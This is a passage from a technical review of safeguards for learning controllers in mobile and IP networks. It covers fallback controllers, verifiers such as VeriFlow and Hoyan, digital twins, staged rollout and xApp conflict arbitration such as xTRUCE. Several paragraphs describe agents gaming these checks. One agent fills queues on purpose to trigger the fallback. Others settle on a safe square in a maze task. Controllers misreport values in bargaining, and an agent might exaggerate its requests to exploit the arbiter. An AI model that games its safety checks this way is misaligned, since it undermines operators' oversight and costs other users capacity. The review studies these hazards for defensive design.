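Switching without prediction achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in violations. Adding prediction removed most of the remaining violations and slightly reduced resource use. With large random errors added to the estimates, however, the system used about as many resources as the baseline alone and still had three times the violations of the version without predictions. An operator who cannot check the accuracy of the estimates may do better switching without predictions.

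Even without added errors, the switch sometimes came slightly late. Liu and colleagues explain that the network's estimates of the baseline's future cost can be wrong in states that were not in its training data. The network is first trained on records of the baseline running the system, and an exploring agent can bring the system into states the baseline would never have caused. OnSlicing keeps updating the estimates as it observes more states, but they are likely to be least accurate when the agent has done something unusual.

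After training, OnSlicing had no violations. The researchers also adapted OnRL, an earlier system for video calls that has a rule-based backup too, and its average SLA violation was 15.4%. OnRL's agents learned from scratch and coordinated poorly with one another, which contributed to the difference, but the result shows that a backup alone does not prevent violations.

OnSlicing has a second check for when the slices' combined requests exceed the equipment's capacity. It increases an internal penalty for using the scarce resource, and each slice's software adjusts its request until the total fits. This took about two rounds on average and led to no SLA violations. Scaling down every request, a common alternative, leaves slices with less than they need, which led to an average SLA violation of 3.66% on the testbed.

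Switching to a trusted controller cannot make up for a lack of capacity. In a separate test with a fixed modulation setting, OnSlicing had no violations on 5G but a violation rate of 0.66% on 4G, where the bandwidth was too small for peak traffic.

### Falling back while the agent keeps adapting

Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues designed a switch to a trusted controller for an agent that never stops learning (*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, 2019). Their agent is a load balancer, which sends each incoming request to one of ten simulated servers. It also decides how long to wait before sending a copy of a slow request to another server. Copies shorten waiting times when traffic is light but overload the servers when it is heavy.

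The fallback takes over when any server's queue reaches 100 requests. It sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue, makes no copies, and keeps control until all queues are empty. The fallback is not an especially good load balancer, but it only needs to empty the queues. It is certain to do so eventually, whatever state the agent left them in, as long as the servers together can handle the load.

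Mao and colleagues also changed what the agent tries to minimise:

$$\sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\, M_i \;+\; \beta \sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\, \mathbb{1}[\text{fallback active at step } i]$$

The first sum is the total time requests spend waiting, where M is the number of unfinished requests between one decision and the next. The second penalizes time under the fallback. With β at 500, each second under the fallback counts as much as 500 extra unfinished requests.

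Without this penalty, the agent would learn to fill a queue on purpose to bring in the fallback. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so the fallback performs better, and bringing it in quickly would improve the agent's score. The agent could then get stuck with that policy. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a maze task, where an agent could either reach the goal or settle for a safe square with a smaller reward. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, two standard training methods soon produced agents that always went there and no longer solved the maze. With a reward of 0.1, one of these methods produced an agent that almost never used the safe square.

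Mao and colleagues proved that a restriction of this kind need not reduce performance. They considered a restricted version of the problem in which entering an unsafe state carries an infinite penalty and the system can never leave that state. If the best policy for the original problem never enters an unsafe state, it is also the best policy for the restricted version. The theorem does not strictly cover their experiment, because requests in the simulation arrive at random and even an excellent policy has some small chance of a queue of 100.

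In that experiment, the workload changed abruptly three times. The mix of request sizes changed first, then the arrival rate doubled, and finally the server speeds changed. Each change made the agent's policy unsuitable, and queues soon passed 100. The fallback kept queues below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds while the agent adapted. Repeated switches to the fallback after a long quiet period also made the agent explore more, because they were a sign that conditions had changed. An agent with no fallback failed early in training, as its queues grew without limit.

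The queues grew well past the trigger of 100 before the fallback shortened them, so an operator has to set the trigger below the level that harms users. After adapting, the agent beat the best fixed rule by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third, in both average and 90th-percentile response time.

Load balancing is well suited to a trusted controller because a simple rule is certain to drain the queues, and the effect of a bad decision fades as they drain. Many network problems have simple rules like this, which engineers can also use to write corrections for controllers that are already trained. Antenna tilt is harder because no known rule is certain to restore coverage from every combination of tilts.

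### When the trusted controller is not good enough

All of these designs assume that the fallback improves matters when it takes over. Aumayr and colleagues name the need for safe baselines as the main limitation of their approach. Vannella and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline matters even when it only supplies data. Besides the operator's rules, they used as a baseline a partly trained agent whose average reward was −0.327. Their method raised this to −0.278, which was still worse than the operator's rules without any learning.

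Work with simulated walking robots gives the clearest evidence that a poor fallback can do harm. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained robots with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region around its normal posture. With inadequate recovery controllers, a two-legged robot had about three times as many falls as with none, and it failed to learn its task.

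The recovery controller for Ant, a four-legged robot, was only moderately reliable. In a test that started from states in which a trained agent had lost control, it succeeded 70–91% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the controllers of two other robots. Agents without a recovery controller fell about 37,600 times during training. With the recovery controller and training rules from two earlier methods, they fell about 52,000 and 55,200 times. The researchers' own training method, which imitates only successful recoveries, reduced the number of falls to 866. But Ant had already fallen 17,723 times while the recovery controller was learning. Counting those falls, the method only roughly halved the total compared with using no recovery controller.

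An operator's rules have usually been in service for years, but mostly in states that the rules themselves produced. A slicing rule that has always kept the urgent queue short has little record of clearing a long one. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before training the agent. For a network, this would mean starting the baseline in a simulator from overloaded queues and extreme antenna tilts as well as from ordinary traffic.

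If there is no trusted controller, the network can return to its previous settings instead. *SlicePlanner* (2026), a slicing system for O-RAN, compares the KPIs after each action with those under the previous configuration and can roll back to it. After repeated rollbacks, the system updates the rules it uses to screen new actions. However, users experience a bad action before it is rolled back, and the old settings help only if they still suit the traffic.

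A reliable fallback can pass on some of its guarantees to the combined system. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a trained agent with a fallback known to bring a system to a target state and keep it there. The agent acts when its estimate of future reward exceeds the last recorded high by a set amount. Otherwise, the agent acts only with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. The combined controller reaches the target at least as reliably as the fallback alone is guaranteed to. The guarantee does not cover limits that must hold along the way, such as a maximum latency.

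It also depends on the agent eventually giving up control. The estimate has an upper bound, so it can rise by the set amount only a limited number of times. If it starts at −100, cannot exceed 0, and has to rise by 5 each time, the agent can act on this basis at most 20 times, apart from the random exceptions. That is reasonable for a robot that has to reach a position and stay there, but a base station has no such end point, so under the same rule the fallback would eventually run it permanently.

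## Checking configuration changes against a model of the whole network

Block allocations and tilt changes mostly affect one cell or queue, so a gate can judge them from local measurements. Changes to routes or device settings can cause faults even when each device's configuration looks reasonable on its own. Each router has forwarding rules that determine which neighbour receives packets for a given range of addresses. If two routers' rules send the same packets to each other, the packets loop until the routers discard them. If a router has no rule for an address, it drops packets for that address, a fault known as a black hole. The gate therefore has to examine the rules of all the routers together.

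### A loop among three routers

Suppose routers A, B and C form a triangle, each link can carry 10 gigabits per second, and a server sits behind C. A has 5 gigabits per second of traffic for the server, and B has 6. A sends its traffic through B, so B has 11 gigabits per second to send over its link to C and drops the excess. The link from A to C is idle. An agent that controls B's rules proposes sending traffic for the server to A instead. This is sensible from B's position, because B's own 6 gigabits per second would easily fit on the idle link.

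But A's rule still sends B any packets addressed to the server. After the change, B would send them back to A, and A would send them to B again. No packets from either router would reach the server, so a loss of about 9% of the traffic would become a complete outage.

A network verifier can find this fault before the change takes effect. It first groups packets that every router treats alike, in this case all packets addressed to the server. It builds the group's forwarding graph, which has an arrow from each router to the next (A → B → C), and replaces B → C with B → A on a copy of the graph. It then follows the arrows from each router and checks the paths against the operator's rules, such as a ban on loops. The path from A goes to B and back to A, so the verifier blocks the change.

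The agent could avoid the loop by also changing A's rule so that A sends packets straight to C. The final graph, B → A → C, has no loop. But if B's change takes effect first, the loop exists until A's change takes effect too. A verifier that tests only the final state would approve both changes and miss the temporary loop. Bilal and colleagues consider it harder to install a new configuration without such temporary faults than to find the configuration.

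### Checking each rule in under a millisecond

In a software-defined network, a central controller sends forwarding rules to the routers, so a program placed between them can check every change. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) is such a program. It checks only the packets that a new rule could affect, whereas earlier verifiers took seconds to hours because they analysed the whole network each time.

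Suppose a rule already covers addresses that start with 11.1, and the controller adds one for all addresses that start with 11. VeriFlow divides the affected addresses into three groups: those below 11.1, those in 11.1 and those above it. It builds a forwarding graph for each group and ignores all other addresses. Operators can add their own tests, such as whether certain traffic always passes through a firewall. They can also decide whether a failed test blocks the rule or only raises an alarm.

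The researchers tested VeriFlow on a simulated network of 172 routers, using 90,000 recorded updates from real internet routing. A check took 0.38 milliseconds on average and less than 1 millisecond for 97.8% of updates. Following the arrows took only about 0.01 milliseconds of this, so extra tests add little delay. The slowest check took 159.2 milliseconds, for an update that affected 511 groups of packets. In a separate test on an emulated network, VeriFlow increased connection setup time by about 15.5% on average.

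Nearly all of these checks would fit into a 10-millisecond control loop. For the few changes that affect many groups, Khurshid and colleagues suggest installing the rule immediately, checking it in parallel and removing it if it fails. Users may then briefly experience the fault. A gate cannot prevent a link failure, and in the simulation VeriFlow took an average of 1.15 seconds to check the network after a link failed.

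### Verifying changes at Alibaba

VeriFlow receives finished forwarding rules. But in many networks, routers compute their own rules by exchanging messages, and engineers control these rules only indirectly, through configuration files. A verifier for these networks has to simulate the exchange to predict which rules the routers will compute.

*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Hoyan, a verifier that checks configuration changes against a model of Alibaba Cloud's global network. The network has more than 2,000 routers, millions of address ranges and billions of traffic flows. On ten servers, Hoyan takes 6.6 minutes to simulate the routes and 3.6 minutes to simulate the traffic. Other verifiers are designed for larger networks. *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, is meant for networks with more than 10,000 switches.

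For each change, an operator states the intended effect, and Hoyan compares this with the simulated result. In one case, an operator wanted to move a list of address ranges from one internet provider to another but used the wrong command, which would have moved all IPv6 addresses, not just those on the list. The listed ranges moved as intended in the simulation, so that test passed. Hoyan found the fault only because its traffic simulation predicted overloaded links. When the operator added a rule that all other routes must stay the same, Hoyan identified the routes that would have moved by mistake.

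Since Alibaba began the Hoyan project, the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration has fallen from 56% to 5%. If the number of other incidents had stayed constant, this would mean about 96% fewer incidents from misconfiguration. Other parts of the network changed over the same years, so Hoyan may not account for the whole drop, but this is strong evidence from a working network that it helps.

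The updates in the VeriFlow test came from ordinary routing protocols, and the changes at Alibaba come from engineers and conventional automation, not from reinforcement learning agents. A verifier can check a change without knowing who proposed it, so the method should also work for agents, but there are two difficulties. First, an agent does not state what its action is meant to do, as an engineer can, so the operator has to rely on standing rules, such as a ban on loops and overloaded links. Second, the check may be too slow. A ten-minute simulation is fast enough for an agent that reconfigures the network every hour, but not for one that acts every second.

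### What a verifier misses

In the three-router example, the graph B → A → C passes the test for loops, but the change only moves the congestion to the link from A to C, which would have to carry all 11 gigabits per second. Changing A's rule alone would solve the problem, with 5 gigabits per second on one link and 6 on the other. The forwarding graph contains no traffic volumes, so a check based on it cannot separate the good change from the bad one.

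Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* that verification at Alibaba had prevented most errors in which traffic could not reach its destination. Overloaded links then became one of the main causes of incidents after changes, so Hoyan now simulates traffic too. But a link whose average load is within its limit can still delay packets during a burst, and neither VeriFlow nor Hoyan predicts whether a video call will freeze.

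The verifier's model can also be wrong. Over six months, Yuan and colleagues traced more than half of Hoyan's accuracy problems to faulty monitoring data, such as missing routes and incorrect network maps. Others came from differences between manufacturers. In one case, Hoyan predicted that a router would split traffic between two links, but the real router sent it all over one because its manufacturer calculated the metric for certain routes differently. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) found that most modelling errors in Batfish, an open-source verifier, came from the variety of configuration features and undocumented interactions among them, not from updates to router software.

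### Trying the change on a digital twin

Operators can reduce such errors by first trying the change on a digital twin of the network. Some twins only calculate how the network would behave. Others, called emulations, run the routers' actual software, so they also reproduce quirks specific to each manufacturer. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) compare the options in *Aether*. Mathematical models cover the largest networks but are the least faithful. Simulations add traffic and are more faithful. Emulations are more faithful still but need much more computing power. A physical copy is the most faithful, but few operators can afford to copy more than a small part of their network.

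Twins are also useful when the physical effects of a change matter. An agent's changes to an optical network can interrupt traffic or degrade the signal, so *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) recommends predicting the result with a twin first. The twin has to stay calibrated to live measurements, and the review rates agents that use one as harder to deploy than agents that control the equipment directly.

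A configuration change can pass its test on the twin and still fail on the real network because the network has changed since. Auge and colleagues handle this by giving each copy of the network a version number. If someone else alters the same part of the configuration before the change goes live, the software tests the change again on the newer version. This method accounts for changes to the configuration but not changes in traffic.

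### Limiting harm with staged rollout and rollback

Verifiers and twins can prevent harm because they test a change before it affects users, while staged rollout and rollback only limit the harm from bad changes that those tests miss. The operator measures the effect on the first few cells before extending the change, and software can automatically roll it back if a measurement crosses a chosen threshold.

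Applying a change to a few cells first can greatly reduce the harm from a bad setting. Suppose the setting cuts off every cell that receives it, and the software takes 15 minutes to detect the problem and one minute to undo the change. If the operator applies it to 200 cells at once, users lose 3,200 cell-minutes of service. If only two cells receive it first, the loss is 32 cell-minutes. Users of those two cells still lose service for 16 minutes, which a verifier that caught the fault would have prevented.

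A small first stage can't reveal every fault. If each of the 200 cells moves its traffic to the same backup link, the first two barely load it, and the overload appears only later in the rollout. A change that breaks only a backup path affects no measurement until the main path fails, which may be months later. A fault can also prevent a rollback by cutting the connection that carries the rollback command. Some routers avoid this by automatically restoring the old settings unless they receive a confirmation within a set time.

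Rollback also requires a reliable way to recognise a bad result. Alibaba's engineers use Hoyan for this when they introduce new equipment. After a change, they simulate how the network should behave and compare that with how it is behaving. The simulation has to finish within minutes so that they can reverse the change if the two differ. The comparison can reveal faults in the equipment that no check of the configuration would have found.

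### Changes proposed by language-model agents

Much of the 2026 work on checking configuration changes concerns language-model agents, which read requests in plain English and write configurations or commands. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that only retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change the network. The studies below involve routers in test environments, and none runs a language model as an xApp.

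*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) shows why a gate is necessary. The study gave nine language models 231 faulty configurations for networks of 20 to 754 nodes, along with a list of symptoms. Batfish then checked whether each proposed repair restored the intended behaviour without breaking anything else. The best model fully repaired 25% of the networks, and many repairs caused new faults. Used as a gate, Batfish could have blocked those repairs, but the original faults would have remained. The paper recommends that the agent revise its proposal after each check.

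Agents do better when they can observe the results of their commands. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets agents configure emulated networks, run diagnostic commands and correct their mistakes before submitting. The best of eight combinations of model and settings completed 85.2% of 480 tasks. The tasks differ from those of Protogeros and colleagues, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Most of the NetConfArena tests check only that the requested behaviour is present, so they can miss side effects such as routes being announced to networks that should not receive them.

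Simple checks have the same weakness. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, used small language models to translate requirements into formal network rules. Their software checks that every location and address range in the translation appears in the request, and that the number of rules roughly matches the number of requirements. Of the translations that passed, 5.6% were wrong. For example, if a request says that Barcelona may reach network 1 and Geneva network 2, a translation that swaps the two networks still has the right names and number of rules. When confidence in a translation is too low, the software passes the request to a larger model, much as other gates hand control to a trusted controller. Passing on 17% of requests raised the overall accuracy to 93.8%, but the larger model alone achieved 99.2%.

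In Aether, built by Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, a person or another program writes the change, and language-model agents help check it before it takes effect. The agents decide what to test, run the tests on a digital twin with tools such as Batfish, and report to a person who makes the final decision. Across eight types of scenario, Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes, taking just under four minutes on average. It did worst on a faulty backup path, which it caught in 60% of runs.

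Aether also blocked many good changes. On average, only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty. Half of the changes in the test were good, so this implies that Aether blocked more than half of the good ones. Auge and colleagues also recreated two past incidents on a laboratory copy of an internet provider's network with 25 routers. One was a routing loop, and the other was a black hole that dropped half of the traffic to some addresses. Aether rejected the faulty change every time, but it again blocked some good ones. Most of these false blocks happened because the language-model agent that searches the network's database wrote faulty queries or misread the answers, not because of errors in the verifier.

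Letting an agent try again after a rejection also gives wrong configurations more chances to pass the check. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes an agent that submits a configuration to a verifier, receives a report of the faults, and revises the configuration until it passes. The reports help the agent correct real mistakes, but the verifier could miss a fault in any of the revisions. If a check passes 5% of wrong configurations, and an agent submits ten that are wrong in unrelated ways, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A reinforcement learning agent that explores thousands of changes would have far more chances to get a wrong one through.

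## Resolving conflicting proposals from several controllers

When several controllers act on the same network, two proposals that are acceptable separately can break a limit together, so checking each one alone is not enough. Suppose the slices in the running example use only (30, 20, 10) blocks. An energy-saving program proposes switching off a radio carrier that supplies 40 of the cell's 100 blocks. The gate approves, because the other 60 blocks cover the present allocation. At the same moment, a program that guarantees throughput for broadband users proposes (30, 60, 10), which the gate also approves because it fits within 100 blocks. If the network applies both, the slices need 100 blocks in a cell that has 60.

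O-RAN makes such combinations more likely because an operator can run xApps from several vendors on one cell. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the automated functions of 4G networks. A single vendor usually wrote all those functions and could design them to work together. xApp vendors cannot do this because each knows only its own software.

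### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two controllers set the same parameter to different values. For example, a load balancer may lower a cell's handover offset to move phones out of a crowded cell, while another controller raises the same offset to stop phones from switching too early. In an indirect conflict, the controllers change different parameters that are known to affect the same thing. Antenna tilt and the handover offset both move the border between two cells.

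An implicit conflict has no known link of this kind and shows up only as a drop in some KPI. If an energy saver switches off a carrier, a throughput program's KPI may fall with no indication of the cause. A gate can detect direct and indirect conflicts before the network applies the actions, but it can detect an implicit one only afterwards. Whether a conflict is implicit therefore depends on what the operator has modelled. The conflict in the evening example is implicit if the gate has no record of how many blocks each carrier supplies, but a gate with that record can prevent it.

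If nothing resolves a direct conflict, the later command replaces the earlier one, and the controller that sent the earlier one is not notified. When its KPI does not improve, that controller sends its command again, so the setting can switch back and forth indefinitely.

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) studied this on an emulated base station with three users. One xApp reduced the number of resource blocks to save energy, and the other increased it to raise throughput. The paper estimated each xApp's influence from how often it acted. If the energy-saving xApp acts every 2 seconds and the throughput xApp every 10, the energy-saving xApp's share of the influence is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/10), or about 83%. The xApp that acts more often therefore has more influence, whatever the operator's priorities are.

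A large disagreement over a setting does not always cause equally large harm to users. When each xApp ran alone, the distributions of allocated blocks were almost completely separate, with a distance of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the distance between the throughput distributions was only 0.34. Brach del Prever and colleagues attribute the difference to the radio and traffic conditions in their test, so the harm might be greater in a busier cell.

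The standards leave much of this open. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) announced the organisation's first technical report on conflict mitigation. The report covers only conflicts between xApps over the E2 interface and makes recommendations for later standards. It does not cover conflicts between an xApp and a slower rApp, where the xApp can contradict the rApp's policy many times before the rApp next updates it.

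### Fixed priorities, waiting and learned arbiters

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to rank the controllers and apply the higher-ranked one's command. This works only if the ranking is right. In *ACCoRD*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2026) compared two rankings in a simulation with eight base stations, a load balancer and a program that prevents failed handovers. They also used reinforcement learning to train an arbiter, which can apply a conflicting command, reject it and make the sender wait 10 seconds, or move the parameter up or down by one step.

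They scored each method by counting dropped connections, blocked calls and needless handovers. A score of 100% would mean that a method was the best in every run, and higher scores are worse:

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned arbiter | 104.1% | 101.4% | 101.6% |
| Handover program first | 102.5% | 104.2% | 105.6% |
| No arbitration | 106.3% | 107.1% | 108.3% |
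| Load balancer first | 116.0% | 113.2% | 111.9% |

The wrong ranking did worse than no arbitration at all. The learned arbiter beat the right ranking in medium and heavy traffic, but only by a few percentage points. In one run that Adamczyk and Kliks examined closely, it rejected every conflicting command in nearly 64% of conflicts, so much of its performance came from leaving the network unchanged. It also has no hard limits and learns by trial and error, so on a live network its decisions would need their own check before taking effect.

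Some conflicts can wait for new measurements. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) considers one program that raises transmit power to improve coverage and another that cuts it to save energy. A gate checks their commands by predicting the signal strength at the worst-served phone, allowing for an error of 3.36 decibels either way. It sets this margin by conformal prediction, the technique behind Hussain and colleagues' traffic margin. Suppose the operator's minimum is −95 dBm (less negative values are stronger). The coverage program asks for 1 decibel more and the energy saver for 1 less, so the predicted signal stays the same. If that prediction is −90 dBm, the signal should stay above the minimum even if the prediction is off by the full margin, so the gate passes both commands. At −102 dBm, it blocks the power cut. At −95 dBm, the outcome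 is uncertain, so the gate holds back the cut and waits up to a second for new measurements.

In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 users, the signal was below the minimum at 92.8% of decisions without any gate, 78.5% when the coverage program always won, and 58.2% with this method. Throughput rose and energy use fell. The paper describes a statistical safety guarantee, but it applies only to conflicts that the gate lets through unchanged, which were 4.8% of the total. It does not guarantee that the signal stays above the minimum.

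Other methods use bargaining to reach a compromise, based on the value each controller reports for different settings. Wadud and colleagues warn that a controller can gain by reporting false values, and found no study of radio networks with a mechanism that makes truthful reporting the best strategy. Training the controllers together can make them cooperate, but it does not guarantee safety when conditions change or the operator adds another program.

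A central shield can also check all the agents' actions together, as in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). If the combination is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. In the evening example, it would block only the carrier switch-off or only the new allocation. The drawback is again scale, because each added controller multiplies the number of joint actions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that centralised shields do not scale.

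### How xTRUCE combines targets

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing joint actions by treating the choice as an optimisation problem. Its arbiter, also called xTRUCE, runs on the near-real-time RIC as the last stage before a command goes to the base station. The arbiter is an independent checker that also computes the action.

Controllers submit targets for the network to meet. For example, a throughput program can submit a target of 3 megabits per second for a user, but it cannot set that user's power or share of the spectrum. Each controller marks its targets as hard requirements or soft preferences. The operator assigns every hard target a priority, which the controllers cannot change. A gateway discards proposals that are malformed, expired or outside the sender's permitted scope. xTRUCE does not assume that the remaining proposals are correct or consistent with one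 another.

The requirements form three layers. The first contains physical limits, such as a cell's maximum power. The second contains the operator's rules, such as a guaranteed rate for protected users and a cap on how far power may change in one step. The third contains the targets, which are the only requirements xTRUCE can relax.

For each priority class ℓ, xTRUCE adds up the squared shortfalls:

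$$V_\ell = \sum_{i \in \text{class } \ell} \beta_i\, \xi_i^{2}$$

Here ξ is the amount by which hard target i is missed, and β is a weight the operator chooses. Squaring discourages solutions that put the whole shortfall on one target. xTRUCE first minimises the total for the top class within the fixed limits. It then does the same for each lower class in turn, without increasing the total for any class above it. If several actions are still tied, a final calculation selects the one that best meets the soft preferences and changes the current settings least.

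Suppose the operator's rules guarantee 30 of the 100 blocks to the urgent slice and 10 to the sensors, and that the targets are also in blocks, for simplicity. The urgent slice's controller requests 40 blocks with top priority, the broadband controller requests 70 with second priority, and the energy saver has a target of at most 80 blocks in use, with third priority. xTRUCE gives the urgent slice 40 blocks and broadband the remaining 50, so the executed action is (40, 50, 10). Broadband is 20 blocks short, and the energy saver misses its target by 20 because all 100 blocks are in use. If all three targets had the same priority and weight, the result would be (30, 55, 10), and the urgent slice would get only its guaranteed minimum.

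Because xTRUCE ranks classes in a strict order, it allows any loss in a lower class to avoid even a slight loss in a higher one. An operator therefore has to be sure that the classes differ that much in importance.

Some decisions, such as switching cells on and off or moving users between them, are too slow or disruptive to repeat at every step. xTRUCE reconsiders these only every few steps, by comparing the options on a list from the operator. In between, it adjusts only power and spectrum shares.

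### When the calculation finishes late

The calculation must finish within one control step. If it does and a separate check confirms that the action meets both fixed layers, xTRUCE executes the action. Otherwise xTRUCE uses a substitute and ignores any late result, which may no longer suit the network.

In steps that compare cell configurations, xTRUCE substitutes the best checked action found before the deadline. In other steps, it repeats the previous action if that action still meets the fixed limits under the latest measurements. Otherwise, it executes a baseline action, which leaves the cell configuration unchanged and uses the least power that satisfies those limits.

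The baseline also comes from an optimisation, a simpler one that xTRUCE runs at the start of each step. The guarantee that an action is always ready therefore depends on this calculation finishing on time.

### Telling controllers why they were refused

After each step, xTRUCE returns a machine-readable certificate. It lists how far each hard target was missed and gives each limit a sensitivity value, which measures how much the result would improve if that limit were slightly looser. A positive value means that the limit is restricting the result. In the block example, the broadband controller would learn that it was 20 blocks short and could lower its request to 50. Each controller sees only the entries for its own targets. The operator sees all of them and can change the priorities or, in exceptional cases, the rules. If the calculation was late, the certificate reports that there are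 no new shortfalls or sensitivity values.

Xia and colleagues tested the certificates with two language models acting as xApps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra started with a target of 20 megabits per second, which the network could not deliver. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 started with a cap of 50 watts per cell, which no working cell in the simulation could meet because its circuits alone draw 50 watts. Each model had 16 rounds to revise its target, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times.

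| Feedback to the language model | Throughput target unmet | Energy target unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 24% of rounds | 29% of rounds |
| Only whether the target was met | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

In the median run, the throughput program needed one round of feedback to reach a feasible target, and the energy program needed three. Claude Sonnet 5 had first set the power cap at exactly the level measured in the previous round, so ordinary fluctuations exceeded it. These figures measure how quickly a controller learns to set a feasible target. They do not show that users received better service, because a controller can also meet its target by lowering it.

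The control loop runs without waiting for these revisions. xTRUCE uses the latest valid proposals, so a slow language model cannot delay a command to the base station. In the simulations, an accepted proposal stays valid for two steps.

### Simulations and the over-the-air test

The main simulations covered 4 cells and 20 users, 3 of whom had a guaranteed rate of 2 megabits per second. Four xApps handled service quality, energy, interference and load, and xTRUCE made a decision every second. In the safety tests, the xApps followed fixed rules, and the researchers corrupted the xApps' proposals to imitate a language model's errors. They ran 600 steps at each level of corruption, from none to complete.

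The evaluation compared xTRUCE with two simpler methods. Direct execution turns the most demanding targets into actions without checking whether they are compatible. Clipping does the same, then scales the actions down until they meet the physical limits.

| Method | Steps that broke a physical limit | Steps that broke a guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clipping | 0% | 65–92% |
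| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

Direct execution broke a physical limit in 99% of steps even when no proposal was corrupted, which shows that sensible controllers can conflict as badly as faulty ones. Clipping kept every action within physical limits but failed to deliver the promised service in most steps, because scaling everything down also takes capacity from protected users. It met the guaranteed rates less often than direct execution, but direct execution probably had an unrealistic advantage, because its simulated actions could use power or spectrum that the cells did not have.

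Neither alternative accounted for the guaranteed rates, so the table shows the value of enforcing them more than the value of xTRUCE's particular method. A projection that included the rates among its limits should also have preserved them.

To isolate the effect of the priorities, the researchers ran a separate test in which they raised the target for ordinary users from 1.5 to 24 megabits per second (Mbps), far more than the cells could supply. With priorities, protected users always came close to their 3 Mbps target, while ordinary users fell up to 21.7 Mbps short of theirs. When all targets had equal priority, protected users missed their target by up to about 0.1 Mbps, ordinary users gained at most 0.7 Mbps, and energy use exceeded its cap by up to 0.8 watts more than it had with priorities. The priorities worked as intended, but they made little difference to protected users, who already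 had a guaranteed rate.

Xia and colleagues also ran xTRUCE on real radio equipment, with one indoor cell and four 5G devices. It allocated 24 resource blocks every tenth of a second, and one device had a guaranteed rate of 0.5 megabits per second. The four xApps again followed fixed rules and sent corrupted proposals. Over 540 steps, all of xTRUCE's actions stayed within the physical limits and met the guaranteed rate. Direct execution stayed within the physical limits in 38–69% of steps, depending on the level of corruption. At the highest level of corruption, 9.4% of clipped actions failed to meet the guaranteed rate.

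The median calculation took 13.3 milliseconds, but 58 of the 540 (10.7%) missed the 100-millisecond deadline. Another 33 finished in time but produced no action that passed the check. xTRUCE therefore executed a substitute action in 91 steps, about one in six. The substitutes met the fixed limits, but they did not account for the controllers' latest targets the way a completed calculation would.

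Larger networks make this more common. In simulations with one to six cells and five users in each, the share of steps with a completed and checked result fell from 100% with 5 users to 71% with 30, even though each step lasted a full second. With 30 users, the median calculation took 98 milliseconds and only about the slowest 5% came close to a second, so some of the missing results may have failed the check, as in the over-the-air test, rather than arrived late. An operator with dozens of cells would have to divide the network into groups, and controllers in different groups could then conflict without any arbiter detecting it.

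### Conditions on "provably safe"

Xia and colleagues call xTRUCE "provably safe" in their paper's title. They prove that every executed action satisfies the fixed limits as the operator has modelled them, whatever the controllers propose. An implicit conflict, which by definition is missing from the model, can still harm users. Wadud and colleagues identify the lack of checks on the network after a conflict has been resolved as one of the main gaps in this field.

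Interference is the weakest part of the model. xTRUCE treats interference as fixed at its last measured value, although it changes whenever neighbouring cells change their power. Suppose a user's signal is 3 times as strong as noise and interference combined, and xTRUCE gives the user just enough spectrum for 2 megabits per second. If noise and interference then rise by half, the signal is only 2 times as strong, and the rate falls to about 1.6 megabits per second. The simulations left a margin for the largest increase in interference that the operator's cap on power changes would allow. That margin covers interference from the cells xTRUCE controls, but not from other transmitters.

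The proof also assumes that a safe baseline action always exists. In the simulations, random seeds determined the users' positions and radio conditions, and the researchers kept only seeds for which the guaranteed rates were reachable. On a real network, a protected user can walk into a basement where no allocation delivers the promised rate. The fixed layers then conflict, and xTRUCE has no rule for deciding which takes priority.

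The over-the-air test was narrower than the simulations because the equipment accepted commands for resource blocks but not for power, so half of the fast controls went untested. The researchers measured once, in advance, the rate that one block delivers, and xTRUCE used this figure to convert rates into blocks. If the signal weakened during operation, an allocation could satisfy the calculation and still give the user less than the guaranteed rate.

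The experiments tested the gate with proposals from fixed rules and language models, so they don't show how a reinforcement learning agent would learn behind it. Such an agent might find ways to exploit the arbiter. Suppose two controllers with the same priority and weight share 60 blocks, and each needs 40. If both request 40, the total squared shortfall is smallest when each gets 30. If one requests 60 instead, it gets 40 and the other gets 20. An agent whose reward depends on its own throughput could learn by trial and error to exaggerate its requests. The fixed limits would still hold, but the other controller's users would lose a third of their capacity.

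## Correction rules for controllers that are already trained

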